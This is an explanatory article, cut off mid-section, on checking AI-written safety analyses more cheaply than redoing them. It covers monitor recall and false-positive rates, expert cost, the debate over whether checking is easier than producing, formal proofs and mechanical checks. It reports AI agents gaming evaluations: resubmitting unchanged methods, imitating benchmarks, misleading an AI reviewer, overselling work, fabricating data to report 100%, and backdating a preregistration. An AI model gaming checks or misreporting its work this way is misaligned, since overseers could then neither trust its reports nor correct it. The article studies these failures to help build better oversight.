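# Checking AI-produced safety analyses more cheaply than producing them

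## What is being checked, and what counts as cheaper

AI safety researchers often investigate how a particular model behaves when its users do something unexpected, and what happens inside the model when it does. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work themselves by reading the model's conversations, running experiments on the network and writing up what they found. AI systems now do much of it, and they produce conclusions faster than people can read them. Somebody still has to check whether those conclusions are right, and if checking a conclusion takes as much time and money as reaching it, handing the work to an AI saves very little.

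An *AI analyst* is an AI system that investigates another AI system, the *target model*, and reports conclusions about the target's safety. The analyst's output is a *safety analysis*, a set of claims with the evidence offered for them. A *checker* is a person, an ordinary program or another AI that tests the analysis.

### What AI analysts do today

Some AI analysts explain what the parts of a network do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it one component of a language model at a time. The agent proposed three to five hypotheses about what the component did, chose experiments to tell them apart, read the results and repeated the process. It made about 14 calls to experimental tools per component before settling on a short description.

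Other analysts look for behaviour that nobody has reported yet. In 2025 Anthropic described an investigator agent that chats with a target model, searches its training data and inspects its internals. In one run the agent hypothesised from the internals alone that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the target.

The most common job is probably labelling transcripts. A transcript records the instructions an AI system was given for a task, the messages it wrote and the tools it called. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) generates thousands of transcripts when it tests AI agents. Each is dozens of pages long, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, so an AI reads them. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce had an AI judge read 8,600 sessions of real work by AI coding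 agents. The judge followed a long rubric and looked, among other things, for "overselling", where the agent leads its user to think the work is more complete or better tested than it is. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions.

### The parts of a model that analysts describe

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Any claim about what happens inside a model is ultimately a claim about its activations.

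A single activation is hard to interpret because it often rises on several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or units inside the model that become active on certain inputs, such as French text. A direction is a weighted combination of activations.

The usual tool for finding features is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. In its simplest version, it takes a list of activations x and computes a longer list f = ReLU(Wx + b), whose entries are the candidate features. W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The autoencoder then builds a copy of x, written x̂, from f. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ·(sum of the entries of f). The squared term rewards an accurate copy, and the λ term penalises using many entries at once, so nearly all of f is zero on any given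 token.

The features an autoencoder finds have no names. It might output feature 4,117 and the passages on which it is active, and someone has to read the passages and label the feature "French text". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. At that size there are far too many features for people to name by hand. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) therefore uses one agent to find the features that mark a category, such as French or German, and another to explain them.

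*Attention heads* are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives weights to the earlier tokens and copies information from the ones with high weights. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence. A set of components that carries out a task together is called a *circuit*. Haklay and colleagues use an 18-head version of this circuit.

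### Five kinds of claim, and a sample report

Suppose a developer asks an AI analyst to examine a new model and gets back a five-part report. The report and its numbers are hypothetical, but each part contains a kind of claim that real analysts make.

1. The report gives 1,000 feature explanations, such as "this feature responds to French text". These are *claims about what a feature responds to*. A checker can take fresh text, predict from the explanation where the feature should be active, and look.

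2. It describes one mechanism: a handful of attention heads, it concludes, make the model go along with users who state a wrong answer. This is a *claim about what causes a behaviour*, and watching the heads cannot establish it. A component may be active every time the behaviour occurs and contribute nothing. The checker has to change the activity of those heads and see whether the model stops giving in.

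3. It labels 5,000 transcripts and marks 40 of them as deceptive. That amounts to a *claim about how often a behaviour occurs*, here 0.8% of the time. Such a figure can go wrong because the labels are wrong, and also because the transcripts are a lopsided selection. In the Transluce study a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of another behaviour, agents weakening the checks on their own work.

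4. It states that the analyst searched for hidden behaviour and found none. A *claim that nothing was found* gives the checker no transcript or feature to look up and find mistaken. All the evidence lies in the search, and its worth depends on whether that search would have turned something up had there been something to find.

5. It concludes that the model is safe to release. This is an *overall safety assessment*, which draws on the other four parts and on matters that none of them covers, like who will use the model and how bad a mistake would be. Developers are often more guarded than this. When Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date", it tied the phrase to scores on one automated audit, which makes it a comparison with earlier models. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic set such an audit beside reports from pilot use, automated monitoring inside the company and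 a review of training data.

A check that works for one of these claims can be useless for another. For example, all 1,000 feature explanations could be correct while the model has a hidden behaviour that involves none of those features.

### Recall, false positives and ground truth

Checkers make mistakes too, of two sorts: they miss real flaws, and they raise the alarm over sound work. To count either, one needs *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer, known independently of both the analyst and the checker. Suppose that 100 of the sample report's 1,000 feature explanations are in fact wrong, and that a checker goes through them all with this result:

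| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation is wrong (100) | 80 caught | 20 missed |
| Explanation is sound (900) | 45 false alarms | 855 rightly passed |

*Recall* is the share of real flaws that the checker flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Neither number means much alone, since a checker that flags everything has perfect recall. Together, under stated settings, they are the checker's *operating point*.

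The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common flaws are. In the table, 80 of 125 flags are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 explanations were wrong, the same checker would catch 8 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so about one flag in seven would be right.

The same two numbers apply to an AI that labels transcripts, and real figures exist for this case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) because it had no ground truth for testing its own AI monitors. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts, of which people reviewed 2,690 by hand. On the reviewed transcripts, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the runs with cheating or deliberate underperformance, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

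The analyst in the sample report cannot be working at that operating point. It flagged 40 of 5,000 transcripts, so even if all 40 were false alarms, its false-positive rate would be about 0.8%. METR's monitors would wrongly flag roughly 250 out of 5,000. An analyst that flags so few transcripts probably misses more cases, unless it is much better at reading them than METR's monitors are. METR sees significant room for improvement where people can accept only very few false positives.

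Reviewing the 40 flagged transcripts would expose the false alarms among them but not the misses. This is still the check people tend to do. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used an AI tool to search its test logs for cheating, and human reviewers confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. Transluce had a second AI model argue against every verdict of "severe". Both steps guard against false alarms but leave recall unchanged. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, recommends also reviewing a sample of the unflagged transcripts.

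Ground truth can itself be uncertain. Dubois and colleagues separate objective questions, which a program or one careful reader can settle, from subjective ones, which need several readers because they often disagree. Their own example, whether an agent refused a task, is close to objective, and their AI labeller chose the right one of four labels 99% of the time. AI labels are less reliable on harder questions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used an AI judge to label 16,118 episodes in which a coding agent had let its user down. The judge matched the experts' agreed labels 82% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time on how severe the damage was. Two human annotators, working separately, had agreed on severity in just 71% of cases. Deciding whether a transcript is "deceptive" seems more like judging severity than judging refusal, so some of the sample report's 40 labels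 may have no clear right answer.

Published expert findings can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in a model called Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. Grading against the published label would have penalized an agent that correctly rejected it.

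Researchers can create a test with a known answer by training a bad behaviour into a target model and seeing whether the analyst finds it. Anthropic tests its agents this way, but warns that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise on their own.

### Three costs

An expert who redoes an analysis starts from the target model, runs new experiments and reaches a second set of conclusions. A checker starts from the existing conclusions and looks for something wrong with them. If the original and redone analyses disagree, that does not show which is mistaken, because, as Haklay and colleagues point out, equally valid explanations can differ in framing and an agent's output can vary a lot from run to run. Redoing is also impractical at volume. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes AI agents that invent and test ways of training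 models to be safer, and these agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them.

"Cheaper" can mean using less computing, fewer expert hours or less elapsed time. Chen and colleagues put model fees for one of their AI researchers at about $4 an hour, and a human researcher at $150 an hour. These prices don't fully reflect availability. A developer can rent more computing the same day, but people who understand attention heads are scarce whatever the pay. Elapsed time matters because models have release dates, and it doesn't always rise with computing or expert hours. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a tool that scans thousands of transcripts in parallel, so a scan can use a lot of computing and still finish quickly, while 400 hours of work takes one expert ten weeks.

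For the sample report, assume the following:

- The analyst used $2,000 of computing to produce it.
- Experts would need 400 hours to redo it.
- A person needs 5 minutes to read a transcript.
- A person needs 30 minutes to settle a disputed claim.

Reading the 40 marked transcripts then takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Reading all 5,000 takes 417 hours, which is more than the 400 hours allowed for redoing the whole report, so that allowance is only realistic if the experts screen the transcripts with software and read some of them. Five minutes per transcript is also a low estimate. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 agent runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words, which take at least 40 minutes each to read at an ordinary speed. Five minutes is realistic for short conversations, or for a reader who turns straight to the passage that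 the analyst cites.

At $150 an hour, redoing the report would cost $60,000, thirty times the $2,000 the analyst spent. That $2,000 would buy a little over 13 hours of an expert's time. Whether a check is cheap therefore depends on which of these two costs it is compared with. If all 40 deception labels were in dispute, settling them would take 20 hours and cost $3,000, which is 1.5 times what the report cost to produce but a twentieth of the cost of redoing it.

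## When checking can cost less than producing

Many researchers think that judging a piece of work usually takes less effort than making it. Jan Leike, who led AI safety research at OpenAI at the time, gave this as a reason in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) to expect that AI could take over most of that research while people judged the results. The essay's critics doubted that the principle holds for safety research, and their dispute helps to identify which claims a person can check with little effort.

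### Problems with quick checks

The clearest examples come from mathematics. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes about two dozen trial divisions by hand, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly. If they are right, those problems are inherently harder to solve than to check.

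Leike found the same gap in less exact fields. Football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play, and employers appraise their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. The example closest to safety research is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimated that a paper there takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject. However, two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of decisions, because they would both reject the same paper more than half the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right.

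Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argues more from everyday delegation than from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

Leike also named exceptions, where producing something is easier than checking it. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether scrambled data contains one. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he again granted such cases but maintained that academic research, including alignment research, is not among them. A more awkward exception is code that a reviewer dare not run because it might do damage. Leike conceded that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

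### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, objected that the appeal to NP proves very little, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The analogy supports only the claim that checking is easier than solving *where checking is easy*, which doesn't help decide whether safety research is such a case.

Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Anybody can do this with one line that prints "hello". But no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Even a short program can be hard to check. In a few minutes, someone could write a program that tests the whole numbers in order and stops at the first counterexample to some unproved conjecture. To know whether it halts, the checker has to settle the conjecture.

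Christiano replied that nobody needs to judge every program. A customer who orders a program that halts can reject any program that is hard to judge and ask for a simpler one. A developer could likewise refuse any AI analysis that its staff cannot follow. Another reply was that a checker can always ignore the submitted answer and solve the problem again, so checking never has to take more work than producing. That is true of problems with one right answer and a reliable way to reach it, but safety analyses seldom have either. Redoing the sample report would take the full 400 expert hours.

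Wentworth thought sending work back would do little against an author who is looking for whatever the checker will miss. Secure software is easier to write than to verify, because the reviewer has to rule out every attack. Christiano agreed that finding a security hole is hard, but pointed out that once somebody has shown where it is, confirming it is easy because the checker can carry out the attack. In a contest for malicious code that looks innocent, even laypeople can see the winning tricks soon after someone points them out. Wentworth replied that people would not notice when this fails, and that juries often cannot tell which lawyer has found a real hole in the other's evidence.

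Both of them seem to be right, but about different claims. A claim that a specific flaw exists is often easy to check, while a claim that there are no flaws often isn't. A critic who says that the feature in the sample report does not respond to French text can produce French passages that leave it inactive, and anyone can confirm them in minutes. No comparable set of examples could confirm the claim that the analyst found no hidden behaviour.

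Selection makes matters worse. Commenting on Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth argued that choosing strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Christiano thought the outcome depends on how long the evaluation lasts. In his view, fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but good work soon becomes easier when well-informed critics have time to look for flaws. If he is right, the checks that take the least effort are also the easiest to fool.

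Leike also argued that if safety research were no easier to judge than to do, a person who solved the problem could never convince anyone else, so the field would be in trouble even without AI. But as Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, human reviewers usually have, besides the work itself, good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest work. A manager's code review might catch every innocent mistake and still miss a bug that an employee has hidden on purpose. A checker's recall on honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to its recall on deliberate flaws.

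### A proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, checking has recently come to take almost no effort. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced one example in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The conjecture, open since 2008, implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted it.

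In the proof assistant Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A central part of the program, the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, regardless of whether the author is honest. Scott Aaronson, who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, was convinced by an AI's proof of it before he understood the proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) explained that he was convinced because Lean had certified the proof and human experts had gone through it.

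Lean can also check proofs that are too long for a person to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 24 years to read full time at ten seconds a line.

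The kernel can have bugs too. Past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to prove something false. But as of November 2026, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had.

People still have to make sure that the formal theorem is the one they care about. In a public benchmark run by Lean, people carefully review each new problem and a program verifies the solutions. People also have to draw the right conclusion from the theorem, which Lean cannot check for them. After the Aaronson-Ambainis proof came out, a computer science professor told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. But the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which Aaronson and Ambainis had never believed in, and does not affect the famous ones.

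Most safety claims cannot be stated precisely enough for a system like Lean to check. "This feature responds to French text" has no exact meaning until someone decides whether a French surname in an English sentence counts, and how active the feature has to be. "Deceptive" is even harder to define. Even with perfect definitions, the claims would still depend on what real users will type, which nobody can derive from axioms. Also, a formal proof fails if a step is missing, but an analyst can leave out the one experiment that would have refuted its conclusion and still produce a report in which every sentence is true.

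### Judging by a number, by experiment or by thought alone

Few safety claims can be proved, but many can be tested, some much more easily than others. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

In "number go up" work, evaluators ask whether a definite measurement improved, such as how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong. In "normal science", which covers fields like biology and physics, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether the interpretation fits the other data. Those questions are fuzzier, but evaluators keep correcting their answers through new experiments and mathematics, and experts have a fairly good record of reaching agreement. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, evaluators can only think and argue, and disagreements last. Work can involve difficult ideas without being conceptual research. Carlsmith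 excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, a huge conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

The sample report contains all of these. A checker can score its feature explanations and test the claimed mechanism by experiment. The conclusion that the model is safe to release is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine very different pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith makes the same point about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

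Wentworth doubts that the conceptual part stays so neatly separate. Two measurements of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a released chemical signal gave roughly 1 and 10 milliseconds, and Wentworth expects that both would hold up if someone repeated them. Wentworth's explanation is that one of them actually measured how long the chemical takes to clear the gap between the cells. Repeating the measurements wouldn't reveal this, so somebody has to think of it. Carlsmith replied that experimenters can test the explanation once somebody has proposed it. That seems right, but it leaves a problem for anyone who relies on a score, because a score is easy to read but useful only if someone has already worked out what it measures.

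### Automated researchers with a score to beat

In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, people did that thinking in advance. They chose ten known failures of language models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each failure, they picked three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed way of scoring.

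Five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained a small target model for about 30 minutes, and submitted the model to a separate evaluator. The agent saw the scores, but never the test questions, and tried again.

For each benchmark, the evaluator computed how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

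closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The gap on each benchmark is the difference between the untrained model's score and the optimum. If those are 0.5 and 1, a method that reaches 0.8 closes 0.6 of the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of three gaps therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.6. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

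A method can do well on the tests it was tuned for and fail elsewhere, so the researchers tried the results in new settings. On a hidden benchmark, which the agents did not know about, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then used Petri, an auditing tool that simulates situations designed to bring out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. There, the chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. Petri was the cleanest of these tests because the researchers had not used it to select methods, whereas they had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to carry forward. Gains did not generalise, however, when agents optimised for a single benchmark.

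The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. At the study's rates, a 48-hour run with five agents costs at most $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 it costs for one person to develop one idea for eight hours.

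*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the paper version of the study, reports that some of the agents cheated. An AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods, and Claude Opus 4.8 then read each suspicious record in full. Claude confirmed cheating in 39 cases (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In 26, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, it had built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The monitor's recall is unknown, so the true share could be higher. The agents also weren't trying very hard to hide their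 cheating.

This is about as favourable a case as safety research offers, because a program could check 150 times whether a method lowered the scores for bad behaviour without lowering those for ability. Chen and colleagues say that the benchmarks are only proxies for how models behave in real use, and that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. Agents also cannot work this way on a failure that nobody has noticed yet, because it has no benchmark.

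### The risk that remains after a pass

Most checks are less reliable than Lean, so a claim that passes may still be wrong. How likely that is depends on the share of claims that were wrong to begin with (p), the checker's recall (r), and its false-positive rate (f).

Take N claims. Of these, pN are wrong, and the checker misses a share 1 − r of them, so p(1 − r)N wrong claims pass. The other (1 − p)N are sound, and (1 − p)(1 − f)N of those pass. The chance that a claim is wrong, given that it passed, is the number of wrong claims that passed divided by the number of all claims that passed. N cancels:

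P(wrong | passed) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the analyst is less accurate than in the earlier example, and 200 of the sample report's 1,000 feature explanations are wrong (p = 0.2). The table shows the results for four hypothetical checkers and the time experts would need to settle every flag at 30 minutes each.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Wrong ones that pass | Sound ones that pass | Chance that a pass is wrong | Flags | Expert hours |
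|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 20 | 672 | 2.9% | 308 | 154 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 60 | 672 | 8.2% | 268 | 134 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 60 | 760 | 7.3% | 180 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 140 | 672 | 17.2% | 188 | 94 |

A recall of 0.7 reduces the risk from 20% to about 8%. A recall of 0.3 reduces it only to about 17%, and the experts still spend 94 hours on the flags. If recall were as low as the false-positive rate, the formula would return p, so a pass would not change the estimated risk. Lowering the false-positive rate barely changes the risk but saves 44 hours of work, as the two rows with a recall of 0.7 show.

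The expert's hours are easy to overlook because running the checker may cost only a few dollars. With a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.16, the checker flags 140 wrong explanations and 128 sound ones, and an expert has to review all 268 to tell them apart. At $150 an hour, the 134 hours of review cost $20,100, ten times what the analyst spent on the entire report. That time is also a third of the 400 hours needed to redo the report, and it covers only the first of the report's five parts.

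The developer could avoid this work by discarding everything the checker flags. That would lose 128 sound explanations, which may be acceptable if nobody needs a complete set. Discarding flagged transcripts would be reckless, because they could include the worst behaviour in the collection.

Sending the flagged explanations back to the analyst, as Christiano's reply suggests, looks like a better option, but Wentworth's point about selection still applies. With a recall of 0.7, a wrong explanation has a 30% chance of passing. If the analyst rewords it twice without correcting it, and each attempt has an independent 30% chance, the probability that at least one of the three versions passes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The agents that resubmitted unchanged methods to Chen and colleagues' evaluator also got repeated chances to pass. A developer who allows resubmissions therefore needs to count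 them, or to judge the final version with a check the analyst has not already faced.

### Why expert time sets the limit

If an analysis costs c in computing and takes h hours of an expert's time at a wage w, the total cost is c + wh. As AI gets cheaper, c falls towards zero, but the total can't fall below wh. For the feature explanations in the sample report, the analyst's $2,000 and the experts' $20,100 add up to $22,100. If the analyst became a hundred times cheaper, the total would fall by 9%, to $20,120.

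The time experts need to settle flags also limits how many reports they can handle. Five experts who each work 40 hours a week can settle the flags from about one and a half such reports a week, whether the analyst takes a month or a minute to write each one. That is three times as many reports as they could redo at 400 hours each. They can handle more only if the checker raises fewer false alarms, the analyst makes fewer mistakes, or each flag takes less time to settle.

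Chen and colleagues largely avoided this limit because their expert time did not grow with the number of methods. People chose and validated the benchmarks once for each failure, and the evaluator could then score any number of methods. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need fresh curation as models become more capable, but curating a new set for each generation of models takes far less work than having an expert judge every method.

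Carlsmith also suggests letting the automated research continue while people review it, so that they hold up the work only when they find a problem. This saves elapsed time but no expert hours. If the analyst produces ten reports a week and the experts can settle one and a half, 34 reports are waiting after four weeks. That backlog may be tolerable in exploratory research, where a team can discard a bad result and start again, but a developer that relies on one of the waiting reports to release a model may not get a second try.

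## Mechanical checks and a second AI reader

Expert time is the scarce resource, so it makes sense to begin with checks that need almost none. At almost no cost, an ordinary program can compare a number in a safety analysis with the file it came from. For the program to find that file, the analyst has to give the location of the evidence along with each number.

CrossAudit, a system that checks AI-written work, follows the principle that "the model names its evidence, and code verifies it". After the code has run, a second AI model reads the same files and looks for mistakes. This second model comes from a different company than the model that did the work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measures how much the code and the AI reader each catch.

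### Tracing numbers to their source

Suppose the sample report gives the average activity of its "French text" feature as 0.91 on French passages and 0.03 on English ones. CrossAudit requires the analyst to give, for each number, a file name and the exact text in that file that contains it. A program opens the file and checks the number against it. If they differ, the check fails, and the AI reader cannot overrule it.

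Finding 0.91 in the results is not enough to verify a reported 0.91, because a large analysis will contain that value many times. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which covers misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents, uses such a search only as a baseline. Its method also records each value's context, such as its column header. It accepts only machine-written result files, since a number in an agent's notes does not show that an experiment produced it. *VeriLoop* (2026) adds rules for common errors. For example, a number attributed to a particular log must appear in that log, and a loss in the log must not be reported as a gain.

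Numbers can also go out of date. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes a script that confirmed all 77 numerical claims in a manuscript against the result files, and a separate search for figures left over from before a bug fix.

A schema check tests the form of the results. The schema lists the fields a file must have and the kind of value each can hold, so a program can reject a percentage above 100 or a transcript with two contradictory labels. CrossAudit also rejects quantities without units, and calculations reported as converged that don't meet their own threshold.

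All these checks test the numbers but not the sentences around them. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. When the prompt suggested what to expect, the agents' overall estimates and verdicts did not shift, but the way they described their results did, and a check on the numbers would have missed that change.

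### Running the code again

Tracing shows that the report matches the log, but the checker has to rerun the code to find out whether it produces the logged results.

AI models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the analyst should save every answer. The checker can then recompute the totals exactly and repeat only some of the model calls. Counting the sample report's saved labels takes seconds and must give 40 deceptive transcripts out of 5,000. Labelling the transcripts again would take much more compute and might give 43, even if neither count is a mistake.

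The checker also needs the original configuration. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for 15 kinds of failure in cybersecurity benchmarks but could not always measure a failure's effect, sometimes because the original configuration was lost.

A more serious weakness is that wrong code gives the same wrong answer when it is rerun. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that code can run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found a similar problem when they tested two AI systems that carry out whole research projects. They randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the test data, so no honest method could be expected to score much above 80%. One system, The AI Scientist v2, still reported 100% in two of its runs. It had used a subset of the data or made up new data, and its papers did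 not always mention this. The 100% would have matched the log, and rerunning the code would probably have reproduced it.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Neither tracing nor re-running reveals what the analyst left out. If the analyst labels the transcripts with five different prompts, finds deception rates between 0.2% and 3%, and reports only one of those rates, it would still pass both checks.

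Luo and colleagues measured how much good-looking results influence which experiment such a system picks. They gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system had never picked that candidate before the change, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists choices the plan should fix, including the model, the prompt wording and whether the researcher may redesign the experiment after seeing the outcome.

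However, preregistration protects against selection only if the data do not exist yet, and anyone can try out prompts on a released model before registering one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the whole procedure and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, which they took to be none because public chatbots did not exist yet. Prompts and settings that produced a false effect on one model did not produce it on the next in 73.9% of cases for this question and 72.7% for the other. In a test they preregistered, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

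A developer could use this idea without waiting for a new model by fixing the labelling prompt first and then having the target model produce fresh transcripts. The developer would also need a registration date that the analyst cannot set. The AI agent that ran Dong's studies registered one analysis a day after computing the result, in a document stating that registration came first. Dong withdrew the document and disclosed what had happened.

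Registration is a poor fit for an open-ended search for hidden behaviour, because the analyst has to follow up whatever the search finds. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) instead proposes recording every attempt, limiting what the agent may change, and testing the final result on data that the search never touched. *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a program can replay an agent's search, unlike a person's. In principle, a checker could replay the search on datasets that contain no effect and count how often it still finds one.

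### Errors that agree with each other

For the study of reported results, Dong built a small package around each of 74 correct programs from SciCode, a collection of scientific programming problems. Each package contained the program, its inputs, a log, a results file and a short report, and came in a sound and a faulty version. In 49 of the faulty versions, the files disagreed, for instance because the report had a flipped sign or two swapped digits. In the other 25, the log, results file and report all contained the same wrong number, either a thousand times too large or 5% off.

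The mechanical checks flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the 25 consistently wrong ones, as expected of checks that only compare files. They raised no false alarms. The AI reader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, went through each package four times and flagged 23 of the 25 consistently wrong packages, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one package, it calculated a value of 1 where the report had 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were based on incorrect calculations of its own.

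The AI reader also flagged 12 of the 74 packages that Dong had intended to be sound. Eight of these had real defects, and the other four flags were mistakes.

Running the programs again exposed 70 of the 74 faults. It missed the other four because the correct results were so close to zero that the error fell within the standard rounding tolerance. Re-running is therefore the better check for this kind of error when it is practical and the program is correct, as all 74 programs were.

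In a separate study on checking data, Dong drew 280 tables of 120 rows each from four scientific datasets and damaged half of them, each in one of seven ways. A program written from the datasets' documentation checked for impossible values, duplicate rows and similar faults.

| Checker | Faulty tables flagged (of 140) | Sound tables flagged (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 92 | 0 |
| AI reader, four readings | 65 | 4 |
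| Either | 112 | 4 |

Together, the program and the AI reader caught 80% of the faulty tables and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the sound ones. The program caught 92 faulty tables, and the AI reader caught 20 more, correctly identifying the fault in 18 of them. In one, it noticed that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6, a value that was in a different unit. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicate rows and all 20 in which some values of the main variable had been shuffled between rows. It did worse than the program on every type of fault the program was designed to find.

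These results show a sensible division of labour, but the percentages may not carry over to a real safety analysis. Dong planted all the faults in these two studies, and the packages were small enough for a model to work through by hand. A real analysis might cover a feature's activity over millions of tokens, which is too much to check that way. Even with only 120 rows, the AI reader missed faults that required comparing many of them.

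### What extra readings, another model and a new instruction buy

To test the AI reader on ordinary code, Dong had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 write short programs. A program counted as defective if it passed the tests Haiku could see but failed a hidden set, and as correct if it passed both. This produced 110 defective programs. Dong measured the false-positive rate on a random sample of 150 correct ones. The AI readers never saw the hidden tests.

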